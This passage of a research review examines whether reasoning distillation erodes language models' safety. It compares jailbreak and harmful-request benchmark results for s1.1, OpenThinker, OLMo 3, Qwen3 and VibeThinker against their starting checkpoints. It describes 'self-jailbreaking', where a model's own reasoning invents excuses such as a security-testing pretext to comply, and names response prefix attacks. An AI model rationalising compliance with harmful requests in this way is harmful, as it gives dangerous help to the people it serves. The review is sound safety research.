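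Results for an NVIDIA model suggest that the loss is avoidable. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Llama 3.3 family with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Attacks succeeded 53.50% of the time against NVIDIA's model and 58.64% against Meta's. Because the two models differ in size, this comparison is less exact than the one between DeepSeek's distilled model and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

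The 70B student's safety scores are also close to those of students that started from base checkpoints. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it was only about 5 points safer than the 32B student on StrongReject and 10 points safer on WildJailbreak. In Chinese, its responsibility rate was only slightly above the other students' range. DeepSeek's data may have moved all six students towards a similar level of safety, making the 70B model less safe than it was at the start and the others safer. This is a conjecture, because the students differ in size and family as well as starting checkpoint.

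## Reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct models

The 70B pair covers one training run on data that DeepSeek never published. Smaller projects have released both their students and their training data. Among them, s1.1, LIMO and OpenThinker all started from instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which refuse most plainly harmful requests. If the students refuse fewer of these requests, they have lost refusals that their starting checkpoints had.

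These starting checkpoints are well documented, though some of the documentation is second-hand. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenThoughts* how they developed the OpenThinker series, including the newest model, OpenThinker3-7B, which they fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Safety researchers have mostly tested the first OpenThinker models, which Zhao and colleagues list as starting from the 7B and 32B instruct checkpoints. They also list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting checkpoint for s1.1-32B. Yong and Bach (2025) report in *Self-Jailbreaking* that s1.1-7B started from the 7B instruct checkpoint, and they trained their own variants from that checkpoint. LIMO's starting checkpoint is the least well documented, because the evidence comes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues and a safety paper that misidentifies another model's starting checkpoint.

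### *Safety Tax* without its mismatched pair

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether safety training makes a reasoning model worse at reasoning. They first measured how much the reasoning training had reduced safety by giving each model 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model released with that dataset marked as harmful.

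| Model | Starting checkpoint | Kind of pair | Harmful score | Increase over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | n/a | reference | 16.70 | n/a |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | matched | 60.40 | 43.7 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | matched | 29.50 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | mismatched | 50.70 | 34.0 |

Huang and colleagues write that all three reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but DeepSeek's distilled model did not. Excluding it lowers the average increase in harmful answers only from 30.2 to 28.3 points, and the finding that reasoning training reduced safety still holds for s1.1 and LIMO, which did start from the instruct model. LIMO's increase, the smaller of the two, is 128 more harmful answers, far too many to be due to chance.

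Despite the 34-point increase, DeepSeek's student could still be safer than its base checkpoint, Qwen2.5-32B, if that checkpoint would have scored above 50.7 on the same questions. A score that high is possible, because the smaller base checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B refused only 35% of BeaverTails requests. But it is far from certain, because some answers that are not refusals are harmless.

The error does undermine a second claim, Huang and colleagues' suggestion that harmfulness rises in proportion to reasoning ability. They base it on the three models ranking in the same order on both. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, s1.1 scored 58.59, DeepSeek's student 55.56 and LIMO 49.49. Without DeepSeek's student, only two models remain, and they have an even chance of ranking the same way by accident.

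s1.1 and LIMO started from the same checkpoint and used about the same number of examples (1,000 and 817), yet their losses differ by 31 points. The content of the examples or the training settings must account for the difference. No single figure can therefore stand for the cost of reasoning distillation, even for one starting checkpoint.

The harmful score also includes some mild offences. One question asks for "the f word" in Spanish. s1.1 worked out an answer at length, and the moderation model labelled it as hate speech and offensive language. The judge applied the same standard to the instruct model, so the 43.7-point increase is real, but not all of it comes from dangerous answers.

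Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal. It cut s1.1's harmful score to 0.8, well below the instruct model's, but it also cut s1.1's average score on three reasoning tests from 63.4 to 32.5, below the instruct model's 40.8. A second set, taken from SafeChain, contains long reasoning about safety. It preserved more of s1.1's reasoning ability but left the harmful score at 30.8, and it did not help LIMO at all.

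### Large losses on plain requests

Zhao and colleagues tested three more matched pairs in the same way as the 70B pair. The table lists the starting checkpoint's refusal rate, then the student's, in percent.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.21 / 37.29 | 10.70 / 12.45 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00 / 46.04 | 13.30 / 5.80 |
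| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00 / 49.38 | 13.30 / 4.90 |

The students lost between 46 and 58 points on the plain requests in StrongReject. These drops are among the clearest reported losses of safety in any distilled model, because the starting checkpoints refused almost all of the requests and the students refused fewer than half. The changes on WildJailbreak are small because the instruct models already complied with most of its disguised requests.

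DeepSeek's 70B student lost only 6.5 points on StrongReject in the same study. The training data may partly explain this smaller loss. OpenThoughts-114K, which was used to train the two OpenThinker models, has about 89,000 mathematics questions, 20,000 on code, 4,000 on science and 1,000 puzzles. It lacks the general examples in DeepSeek's mixture, which may have included refusals. The 70B student also differs in size, model family and training settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the general examples limited the loss.

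A loss of capability would probably make these safety losses look smaller than they are. s1.1-32B fell from 67.07 to 43.77 on MMLU-Pro and from 77.26 to 37.34 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a minimum word count. A less capable model gives vaguer answers, which the StrongReject judge can count as refusals, so some of the students' apparent refusals may be failed attempts to help.

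Kini and colleagues found similarly broad changes in smaller s1.1 models. With a neutral system prompt, their average toxicity score was 41.9, compared with 17.7 for the instruct models. On short questions about whether an action was wrong, the s1.1 models were counted as refusing 82.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the instruct models. These questions were harmless, so the refusals probably reflect trouble giving the required one- or two-word verdict more than new caution. The same instruct averages serve as the baseline for other training methods, so they seem to cover all five of the study's instruct models, including a Llama model. The comparison between averages is therefore not strictly matched, even though each s1.1 model has a matched baseline.

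### How much of the loss depends on reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also made these students skip their reasoning, as they did with the 70B student. The table shows refusal rates on StrongReject.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Student with reasoning | Student without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 | 79.79 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 | 88.54 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 |

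Skipping the reasoning recovered 73% of the lost refusals for OpenThinker-7B and 87% for OpenThinker-32B, but only 34% for s1.1-32B. None of the three returned to its starting level, whereas the 70B student ended above its own. Most of the loss in the OpenThinker models therefore depended on reasoning before answering, while most of the loss in s1.1-32B remained without it.

OpenThinker-7B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 39.04 to 15.96 when it skipped the reasoning, so some of its recovered refusals could be poor answers that offer no specific help. This problem is less likely to affect the result for s1.1-32B, whose score rose from 43.77 to 48.38 without reasoning.

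On WildJailbreak, the reasoning was almost always unsafe even when the answer was safe. OpenThinker-32B gave safe answers to 5.8% of the prompts, but both its reasoning and its answer were safe for only 0.15%. OpenThinker-7B's reasoning and answer were never both safe. A service that shows the reasoning to users would get almost no protection from either model against this kind of prompt.

### Why QwQ-32B needs a separate check

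QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, seems to have kept its safety. It refused 95.00% of the StrongReject requests, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and 10.65% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 13.30% for the Instruct model. Compared with s1.1 and OpenThinker, it seems to show that a 32B Qwen model can learn to reason and still refuse harmful requests.

But nobody outside Qwen can confirm that this is a matched pair. Zhao and colleagues leave QwQ-32B's starting checkpoint blank in their list of models. They say only that Qwen began with a "cold-start checkpoint", a model already prepared for reinforcement learning, without saying what it was made from. Jiang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point for the QwQ model they tested, but their paper came out in February 2025, before QwQ-32B's release, so they must mean the earlier preview version.

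QwQ-32B gained its refusals during later training if Qwen started from a base checkpoint, but if Qwen started from the instruct checkpoint, the model either kept its refusals or lost and relearned them. Qwen also relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, so even if we knew the starting checkpoint, we could infer little about students that only imitate a teacher's reasoning.

### Students that argue themselves into complying

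Yong and Bach tried to explain why students that still recognise harmful requests answer them anyway. They call it self-jailbreaking when a model's own reasoning supplies an excuse to comply, without any trick from the user. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other common excuses were that the question was hypothetical or that the answer could do some good.

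Nine reasoning models received the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, with reasoning limited to 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack. This rule is strict because an answer can score 2 for a single useful detail. Attacks succeeded between 60% and 95% of the time against the reasoning models and less than 5% against the models listed as their starting points.

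Only some of these comparisons are between a model and its own starting checkpoint. The s1.1 comparisons at 7B, 14B and 32B are, because those models were trained from the Qwen2.5 instruct models listed for them. The success rate for s1.1-7B was 80.2%, at least 75 points higher than for its starting checkpoint. This agrees with the large StrongReject losses that Zhao and colleagues found at 32B using a different judge.

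Two of the other models are DeepSeek's Qwen-7B and Llama-8B students, whose starting points the paper lists only as "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1". Their actual starting checkpoints had no safety tuning and are very unlikely to have attack success rates below 5%, so Yong and Bach probably used instruct models as the references. The third, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, was made by training DeepSeek's smallest student further with reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach mention this intermediate step in a footnote but wrongly trace DeepSeek's student back to Qwen2.5-Instruct. They describe self-jailbreaking as a result of training safety-tuned models on harmless reasoning. That description fits s1.1 but not these three models, because none has a safety-tuned model in its documented ancestry.

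Self-jailbreaking can be identified in a single model's reasoning, without a matched pair. GPT-5 searched the reasoning for sentences containing excuses, and it agreed well with human labels on 250 examples (93.9% precision and 93.0% recall). Self-jailbreaking accompanied 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

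Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking explains why models become safer when they skip their reasoning, since the reasoning is where they justify complying. This fits OpenThinker-32B, which recovered most of its refusals without reasoning. It doesn't fully explain s1.1-32B, whose refusal rate without reasoning was still 30 points below that of its starting checkpoint. Self-jailbreaking can account for part of s1.1's loss, but training must also have made the model more likely to comply without reasoning first.

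Adding a few safety examples to the reasoning data can preserve an instruct model's refusals. Yong and Bach trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again on s1.1's 1,000 reasoning examples, plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety. Attacks on the new model succeeded 4.9% of the time on StrongReject, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and 19.7% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 90.7%. Its reasoning scores were no worse. The two models share a starting checkpoint and almost all of their training data, so the added safety examples are the best explanation for the difference.

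Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with Llama. A model trained on the s1 data had a success rate of 81.7%, and adding safety examples reduced it to 8.1%. They call the starting checkpoint only "Llama-3-8b", which could mean the base or the instruct version, and report no score for it in this experiment. The drop shows that the safety examples worked, but without knowing how safe the starting checkpoint was, we can't tell whether the reasoning data removed any safety.

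### An instruct start does not guarantee a loss

The largest safety losses so far come from models that other groups had already released. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained their own models and found a loss in only two of the five instruct models they tried. They fine-tuned each model on reasoning from AM-DeepSeek, a public set of R1's responses to mathematics, code and general problems. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

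The safety test was HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini rated each final answer from 1 to 5, with the reasoning removed, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Starting checkpoint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.00 | 20.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.33 | 25.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first run | 7.00 | 6.33 |
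| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, second run | 7.00 | 4.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B IT | 12.67 | 5.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B Instruct | 34.00 | 30.67 |

The 3B and 7B Qwen models gave about twice as many harmful answers after training. The increases of 31 and 36 answers are larger than chance would normally produce. Rejudging the same responses changed the rates by little more than a percentage point.

The 14B model is the most informative exception. Its harmful rate did not rise in either run, although the first run used 24,000 examples and four times the 3B model's learning rate. Its GPQA score rose from 38.39 to 46.65 in the first run and to 44.20 in the second, so the training had clearly changed the model. Training on R1's reasoning can therefore make a safety-tuned Qwen model better at science questions without making it give more harmful answers.

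Gemma and Ministral are weaker exceptions. Ministral's GPQA score fell from 41.52 to 18.97 and its average on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 26.25 to 2.92, so its harmful rate may have stayed steady partly because it could not give useful answers. Gemma's harmful rate fell by more than half, but its AIME score also fell. Both models scored lower on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Zhu and colleagues do not count either as a case of misalignment caused by reasoning training, because their definition requires the model to keep its reasoning ability.

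These increases are much smaller than those for s1.1 and OpenThinker. The difference could come from LoRA, which limits how much training can change a model, or from the training data. The scoring rules also differ. Yong and Bach count an answer as harmful if it scores 2 or higher, while Zhu and colleagues require at least 3, so answers with one useful detail raise only Yong and Bach's rate.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the 3B Qwen model on 10,000 examples from MetaMathQA, which has step-by-step solutions without R1's long reasoning. Its harmful rate rose from 10.00% to 12.67%, an increase of only eight harmful answers. This could mean that training on R1's style of reasoning harms safety more than training on step-by-step math solutions. But the two datasets also differ in subject and response length, and the MetaMathQA model became slightly worse at reasoning.

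### Distillation can reduce safety without reasoning data

An instruct model can also lose refusals when it is distilled from a teacher that writes no long reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small instruct models from larger instruct models of the same families. They trained the students on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. Each student learned from both the written responses and the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

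All three pairs are matched because each compares a student with itself before training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after distillation, with each model using its usual chat template.

| Student | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.72 / 30.86 | 12.18 / 39.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 16.04 / 51.36 | 11.56 / 19.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.29 / 40.99 | 17.69 / 30.81 |

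The Gemma student's rate rose by 35.32 points on SORRY-Bench, but by only 8 points on HarmBench and 4 on AdvBench. The SORRY-Bench judge measures only compliance, so part of the SORRY-Bench increase may come from safe answers to requests that Gemma used to refuse.

Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on Dolly without a teacher. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 37.14 points, slightly more than with distillation, so the loss of safety did not require a teacher. The result depended heavily on formatting. Without the chat template in the distillation data, Gemma's rate rose by only 3.14 points.

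Both this study and the one by Zhu and colleagues include Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its harmful rate rose by 10.3 points on HEx-PHI after training on R1's reasoning and by 13.1 points on HarmBench after distillation on ordinary instructions. The figures are only roughly comparable because the tests differ, but they don't suggest that reasoning data did more damage to this model. Some of the safety loss in s1.1 and OpenThinker may likewise come simply from fine-tuning an instruct model on data without refusals.

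### Training base and instruct versions on the same data

All these matched pairs fill only the instruct row of the two-by-two design. Two studies come close to covering both rows.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* includes reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all trained on mathematics. But these models were trained with reinforcement learning, not distilled from a teacher, and they come from different projects that used different training algorithms. For supervised fine-tuning, the study relies on s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and it reports an increase in harmfulness. Because that starting checkpoint was safety-tuned, the increase is a real loss of safety, but it isn't evidence about base checkpoints.

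*FalseReject* (2025), a study of how to stop models refusing harmless requests, covers part of the base row. It fine-tuned base checkpoints on 12,000 reasoning examples from OpenThoughts-114K, with or without 1,300 additional safety examples. It used base checkpoints "to avoid confounding from built-in safety tuning", which also affects comparisons of DeepSeek's students. Its main comparison, between students trained with and without the safety examples, isolates the effect of those examples. Measuring the reasoning data's effect would also require a score for the base checkpoint before fine-tuning.

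One more training run could complete the design at 7B. OpenThinker-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B and the OpenThoughts-114K data are all available. A researcher would need to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on that data with OpenThinker's settings, then test all four models on StrongReject. If the new student also refused about 37% of the requests, comparing it with the instruct model would give roughly the right drop in refusals, even though it was trained from the base model. A very different refusal rate would show that mismatched comparisons can't replace matched pairs, even when the training data is the same.

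## OLMo 3 and Qwen3: instruct and reasoning versions of one base model

The two-by-two design is easier to fill in when a developer releases its base checkpoint along with its finished models. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI made an instruct model and a reasoning model from the same base checkpoint, then published all three with the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. Latif and colleagues tested the safety of twelve 7B checkpoints from this family, including the base.

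Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that after ordinary pretraining, they trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, which deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. OLMo 3 Base was therefore trained on some assistant-like text before any instruction tuning.

The institute developed this checkpoint into three kinds of model. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models write out their reasoning first. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went through only reinforcement learning, starting from the base checkpoint.

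### Think compared with Base and Instruct

Latif and colleagues gave each model 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a set of risky prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The table gives the unsafe rates in percent and divides the difference between Think and Instruct into the two parts described earlier.

| | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
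|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Think minus Instruct | +3.7 | +5.5 |
| Think minus Base | −31.4 | −20.1 |
| Base minus Instruct (checkpoint gap) | +35.1 | +25.6 |

The training that produced Think made the base model much safer, but Instruct's training improved its safety more. A study that tested only the two finished models would instead report that reasoning training lowered safety by 4 to 6 points.

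According to the study's abstract, more reasoning "increases the unsafe rate in all cases". For OLMo 3's final models, this is true only when Instruct is the reference. The body of the paper reports that both branches became safer than Base, and that their data and objectives differ too much to attribute the gap between them to reasoning.

That gap is small but probably real. Think gave unsafe answers to 16 more SORRY-Bench requests than Instruct (p = 0.009) and 67 more AILuminate requests (p < 0.001). The first result narrowly misses the stricter threshold of 0.0083, which corrects for the study's six comparisons of this kind. Two other judges ranked the three models in the same order. According to SORRY-Bench's own judge, Base complied with 55.4% of requests, Think with 34.6% and Instruct with 24.1%. Grades based on Llama Guard 2 were Poor for Base, Fair for Think and Good for Instruct.

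Base is harder to score than the other two models. Latif and colleagues gave it each request as plain text to complete but used chat templates for the later models, so the comparison with Base changes the prompt format as well as the weights. Even so, Think would be less safe than Base on SORRY-Bench only if more than 137 of the 170 Base answers scored as unsafe were actually harmless.

Instruct also had a lower length limit than Think (1,024 tokens versus 12,000), which may have cut off some of its answers before they became harmful.

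### Safety at each training stage

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

Both models were already far safer than Base after supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, Think closely resembled a distilled student, because the institute had fine-tuned it on synthetic examples with long reasoning. Think's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 30 points below Base's. A base checkpoint can therefore learn long reasoning and become much safer at the same time, if the training data support both.

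DPO then made both branches less safe. Instruct writes no reasoning, so reasoning can't fully explain this loss. Reinforcement learning made Think safer again on both tests. It made Instruct safer on SORRY-Bench and slightly less safe on AILuminate, but changes of about a point mean little, because two runs of the fine-tuned Instruct model with the same settings gave 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench.

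The gap between Think and Instruct was larger after supervised fine-tuning (5.9 and 9.0 points) than at the end of training (3.7 and 5.5 points). The fine-tuning data are therefore a more likely cause of the gap than the later reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

Ettinger and colleagues summarise these data mainly by the abilities they target. Think's examples cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Instruct's data emphasise function calling (using outside software), conversations with several turns, and short answers more heavily. The summary doesn't include the amount of safety data for either branch. Both probably had some, because training on useful skills alone is unlikely to cut the unsafe rate from 39.0% to 8.9% or 3.0%. If Instruct's data contained more refusals, that could explain its lower unsafe rate even if reasoning did no harm.

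The institute has published both fine-tuning sets, so researchers can count the refusals in each. They could also fine-tune the finished Instruct model on Think's examples, which would supply the fourth model in the two-by-two design and show whether Instruct stays safe after reasoning training.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base

Think's training mixed reasoning with general conversation and probably with safety examples, so the RL-Zero models are a better test of what reasoning training alone does to a base checkpoint. The institute trained separate versions on mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general prompts, plus one on a mixture. The table gives, in percent, their unsafe rates and how often they complied according to SORRY-Bench's own judge.

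| Model | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| RL-Zero Math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero Instruction Following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero Mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| RL-Zero General | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

Training on mathematics had no clear effect. The Math model gave 17 fewer unsafe answers than Base on SORRY-Bench and about 45 more on AILuminate, a net increase of about 28 over 1,636 requests. The change in prompt format could easily account for that difference. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also reports a negligible effect.

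The Instruction Following model had a much lower unsafe rate than Base, which is surprising because its training rewards following precise instructions. It may have learned to satisfy format and length rules while providing little useful content. A judge would mark such answers as safe even if the model never refused.

The General model looks much less safe than Base. Training on general prompts may have rewarded full, helpful answers without penalising harmful ones. But the result depends on the judge. In a separate check, Latif and colleagues had three models judge responses from Base, Math and General.

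| Judge | Base | RL-Zero Math | RL-Zero General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 50 | 46 | 67 |
| GPT | 33 | 41 | 31 |
| Claude Opus | 28 | 20 | 21 |

General is the least safe of the three by Haiku's scores and the safest by GPT's. Haiku was the strictest judge overall and often marked down borderline explanations and long discussions of harmful topics. A model trained to answer general questions fully might write more of both. Opus declined to score some sensitive responses, such as those about chemical and biological weapons, so its rates are less comparable with the others'.

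### Qwen3's thinking switch

Most of the original Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting called thinking mode. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes on the combined SORRY-Bench and AILuminate requests, running the same weights in both modes. The table shows the percentage of final answers that Haiku judged unsafe.

| Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
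|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models but not for the 8B (p = 0.0535). The changes were larger with other judges. The 8B model's compliance rose from 37.1% to 58.6% when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, and the unsafe rate on AILuminate rose from 3.6% to 9.1% when scored by Llama Guard 2.

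Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain these increases. Comparing the modes isolates the effect of reasoning before answering. It doesn't measure how reasoning training changed Qwen3's safety, because the model with thinking turned off has been through that training too.

The earlier tests that made distilled students skip their reasoning isolated the same effect. It was much larger for OpenThinker-7B, at 42.5 points on StrongReject. The tests differ, but Qwen3 may also be more consistent because Qwen trained it to answer both with and without reasoning.

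Li and colleagues at Huawei tested larger hybrid models on SORRY-Bench, including its jailbreak versions but without their own added attack text. They scored the answers both alone and with the reasoning. All figures are unsafe rates in percent.

| Model | Answer, thinking off | Answer, thinking on | Reasoning or answer, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79 | 11.48 | 15.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03 | 13.30 | 21.88 |
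| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47 | 9.25 | 15.43 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92 | 9.12 | 12.31 |

Li and colleagues write that reasoning made Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate 3.1 times as high. The rate was 1.9 times as high when counting only the answers, because more than half of the increase came from cases where unsafe reasoning was followed by a safe answer. The 8B model's answers were 2.7 points less safe with thinking on, which supports the small increase that Latif and colleagues could not confirm. GLM-4.5-Air, a hybrid model from another Chinese developer, gave safer answers when it reasoned.

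Reasoning can also protect a model when an attacker writes the start of its response. Under the stronger version of this attack, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests with thinking off and to none with it on. During its reasoning, the model could detect that the opening text had led it towards harmful content, and then refuse.

### Separate instruct and thinking releases

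Some developers now train two specialised models from a shared base instead of one hybrid. Li and colleagues compared three such pairs: Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B.

In both Qwen pairs, the thinking model was generally less safe on requests without added attack text but resisted response prefix attacks better. Qwen3-Next's thinking model still ranked among the three safest of the 32 models in the study, although that ranking mostly reflects resistance to response prefix attacks. Ministral's reasoning model was less safe than its instruct version throughout.

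As with OLMo's Think and Instruct, neither model in these pairs is the other's starting checkpoint. The Huawei study did not test the shared bases, so it can't show whether reasoning training made any base less safe. OLMo 3's results suggest that both models in a pair can be much safer than their base.

How a developer trains a reasoning model can matter more for safety than whether the model reasons. The July 2025 thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B was far safer than the earlier hybrid of the same size with thinking turned on. On SORRY-Bench, its unsafe rate was 1.97% under the stronger prompt suffix attack, compared with 16.76% for the hybrid. Under the stronger response prefix attack, its rate was 15.20%, compared with 34.95% for the hybrid.

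### VibeThinker-3B and its missing starting checkpoint

Latif and colleagues also compared VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, with a model they call "Qwen2.5-3B". They sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests. VibeThinker's complete responses were unsafe 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the reference model.

The reference was probably Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, although the paper calls it "Qwen2.5-3B", which would be a base checkpoint under Qwen's naming rule. The paper describes the reference as the model VibeThinker was trained from, and elsewhere as instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is the only 3B Qwen2.5 model in the paper's main audit. In a separate test of reworded requests, the paper also uses the shorter name for a model that scores 28.2% on the original requests, exactly the Instruct model's score.

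Neither model was VibeThinker's starting checkpoint. Its developers, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), write in *VibeThinker-3B* that they started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialised in code. WeiboAI's Hugging Face page, *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), lists the same starting checkpoint. The comparison is therefore mismatched, and the two models differ in specialisation as well as instruction tuning.

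Xu and colleagues fine-tuned this checkpoint on reasoning generated by stronger teacher models, along with general chat and instruction-following examples. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, fine-tuned the model on its own best reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning on instructions. They describe no dedicated safety stage. The last stage included "general alignment examples", but its reward models scored open-ended responses for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and Xu and colleagues do not mention scoring for harm. Any refusals VibeThinker learned could have come from the alignment examples or the chat data.

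VibeThinker gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of the requests, so its training made it less safe only if its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, would have had a lower rate. That seems unlikely for a checkpoint with no safety tuning. OLMo 3 Base gave unsafe responses more than a third of the time on the two benchmarks that supplied these requests, though a different judge scored its responses. Training more likely made VibeThinker safer than its starting checkpoint, but nobody has tested that checkpoint on these requests.

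Even the comparison with the instruct model depends on how missing answers are counted. In the main audit, which always chose the most likely next token, VibeThinker often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and it gave no answer to 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. Excluding those requests gives an unsafe rate of 18.3%, higher than the instruct model's 15.5%. Counting them as safe would lower VibeThinker's rate to 11.7%, below the instruct model's. The test with 200 requests avoided most missing answers by sampling tokens more randomly, and VibeThinker gave an answer 97% of the time.

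Latif and colleagues then trained VibeThinker to be safer using 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their responses, and moved the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards the original. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. They call this restoring safety. Since VibeThinker has no documented earlier safety tuning, the training may instead have added safety that the model never had.

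An older model in the series, VibeThinker-1.5B, started from the same checkpoint as DeepSeek's smallest student. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) identifies this checkpoint as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The main audit includes both models and an instruct model of the same size, and the table gives their unsafe rates in percent.

| Model | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 54.5 | 53.6 |
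| DeepSeek's Qwen-1.5B student | 55.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.8 | 5.7 |

The two reasoning models have similar unsafe rates despite their different training, and both could have inherited much of their unsafe behaviour from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Using the instruct model as the reference instead would suggest that each company had made its model 44 to 53 points less safe. Running Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same requests would show how unsafe it was before either company trained it.

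## Evidence inside the model that refusal was learned and then suppressed

If a student complies with harmful requests, its answers alone don't show whether it lost its refusals in training or never learned to refuse.

Researchers have looked for further evidence by examining a student's internal states for signs that it recognises harm or is inclined to refuse, and by retraining the student to see how quickly it starts refusing. Either result would point to earlier safety tuning only if models without such tuning produced a different result.

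### Linear probes and refusal directions

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so each prompt becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

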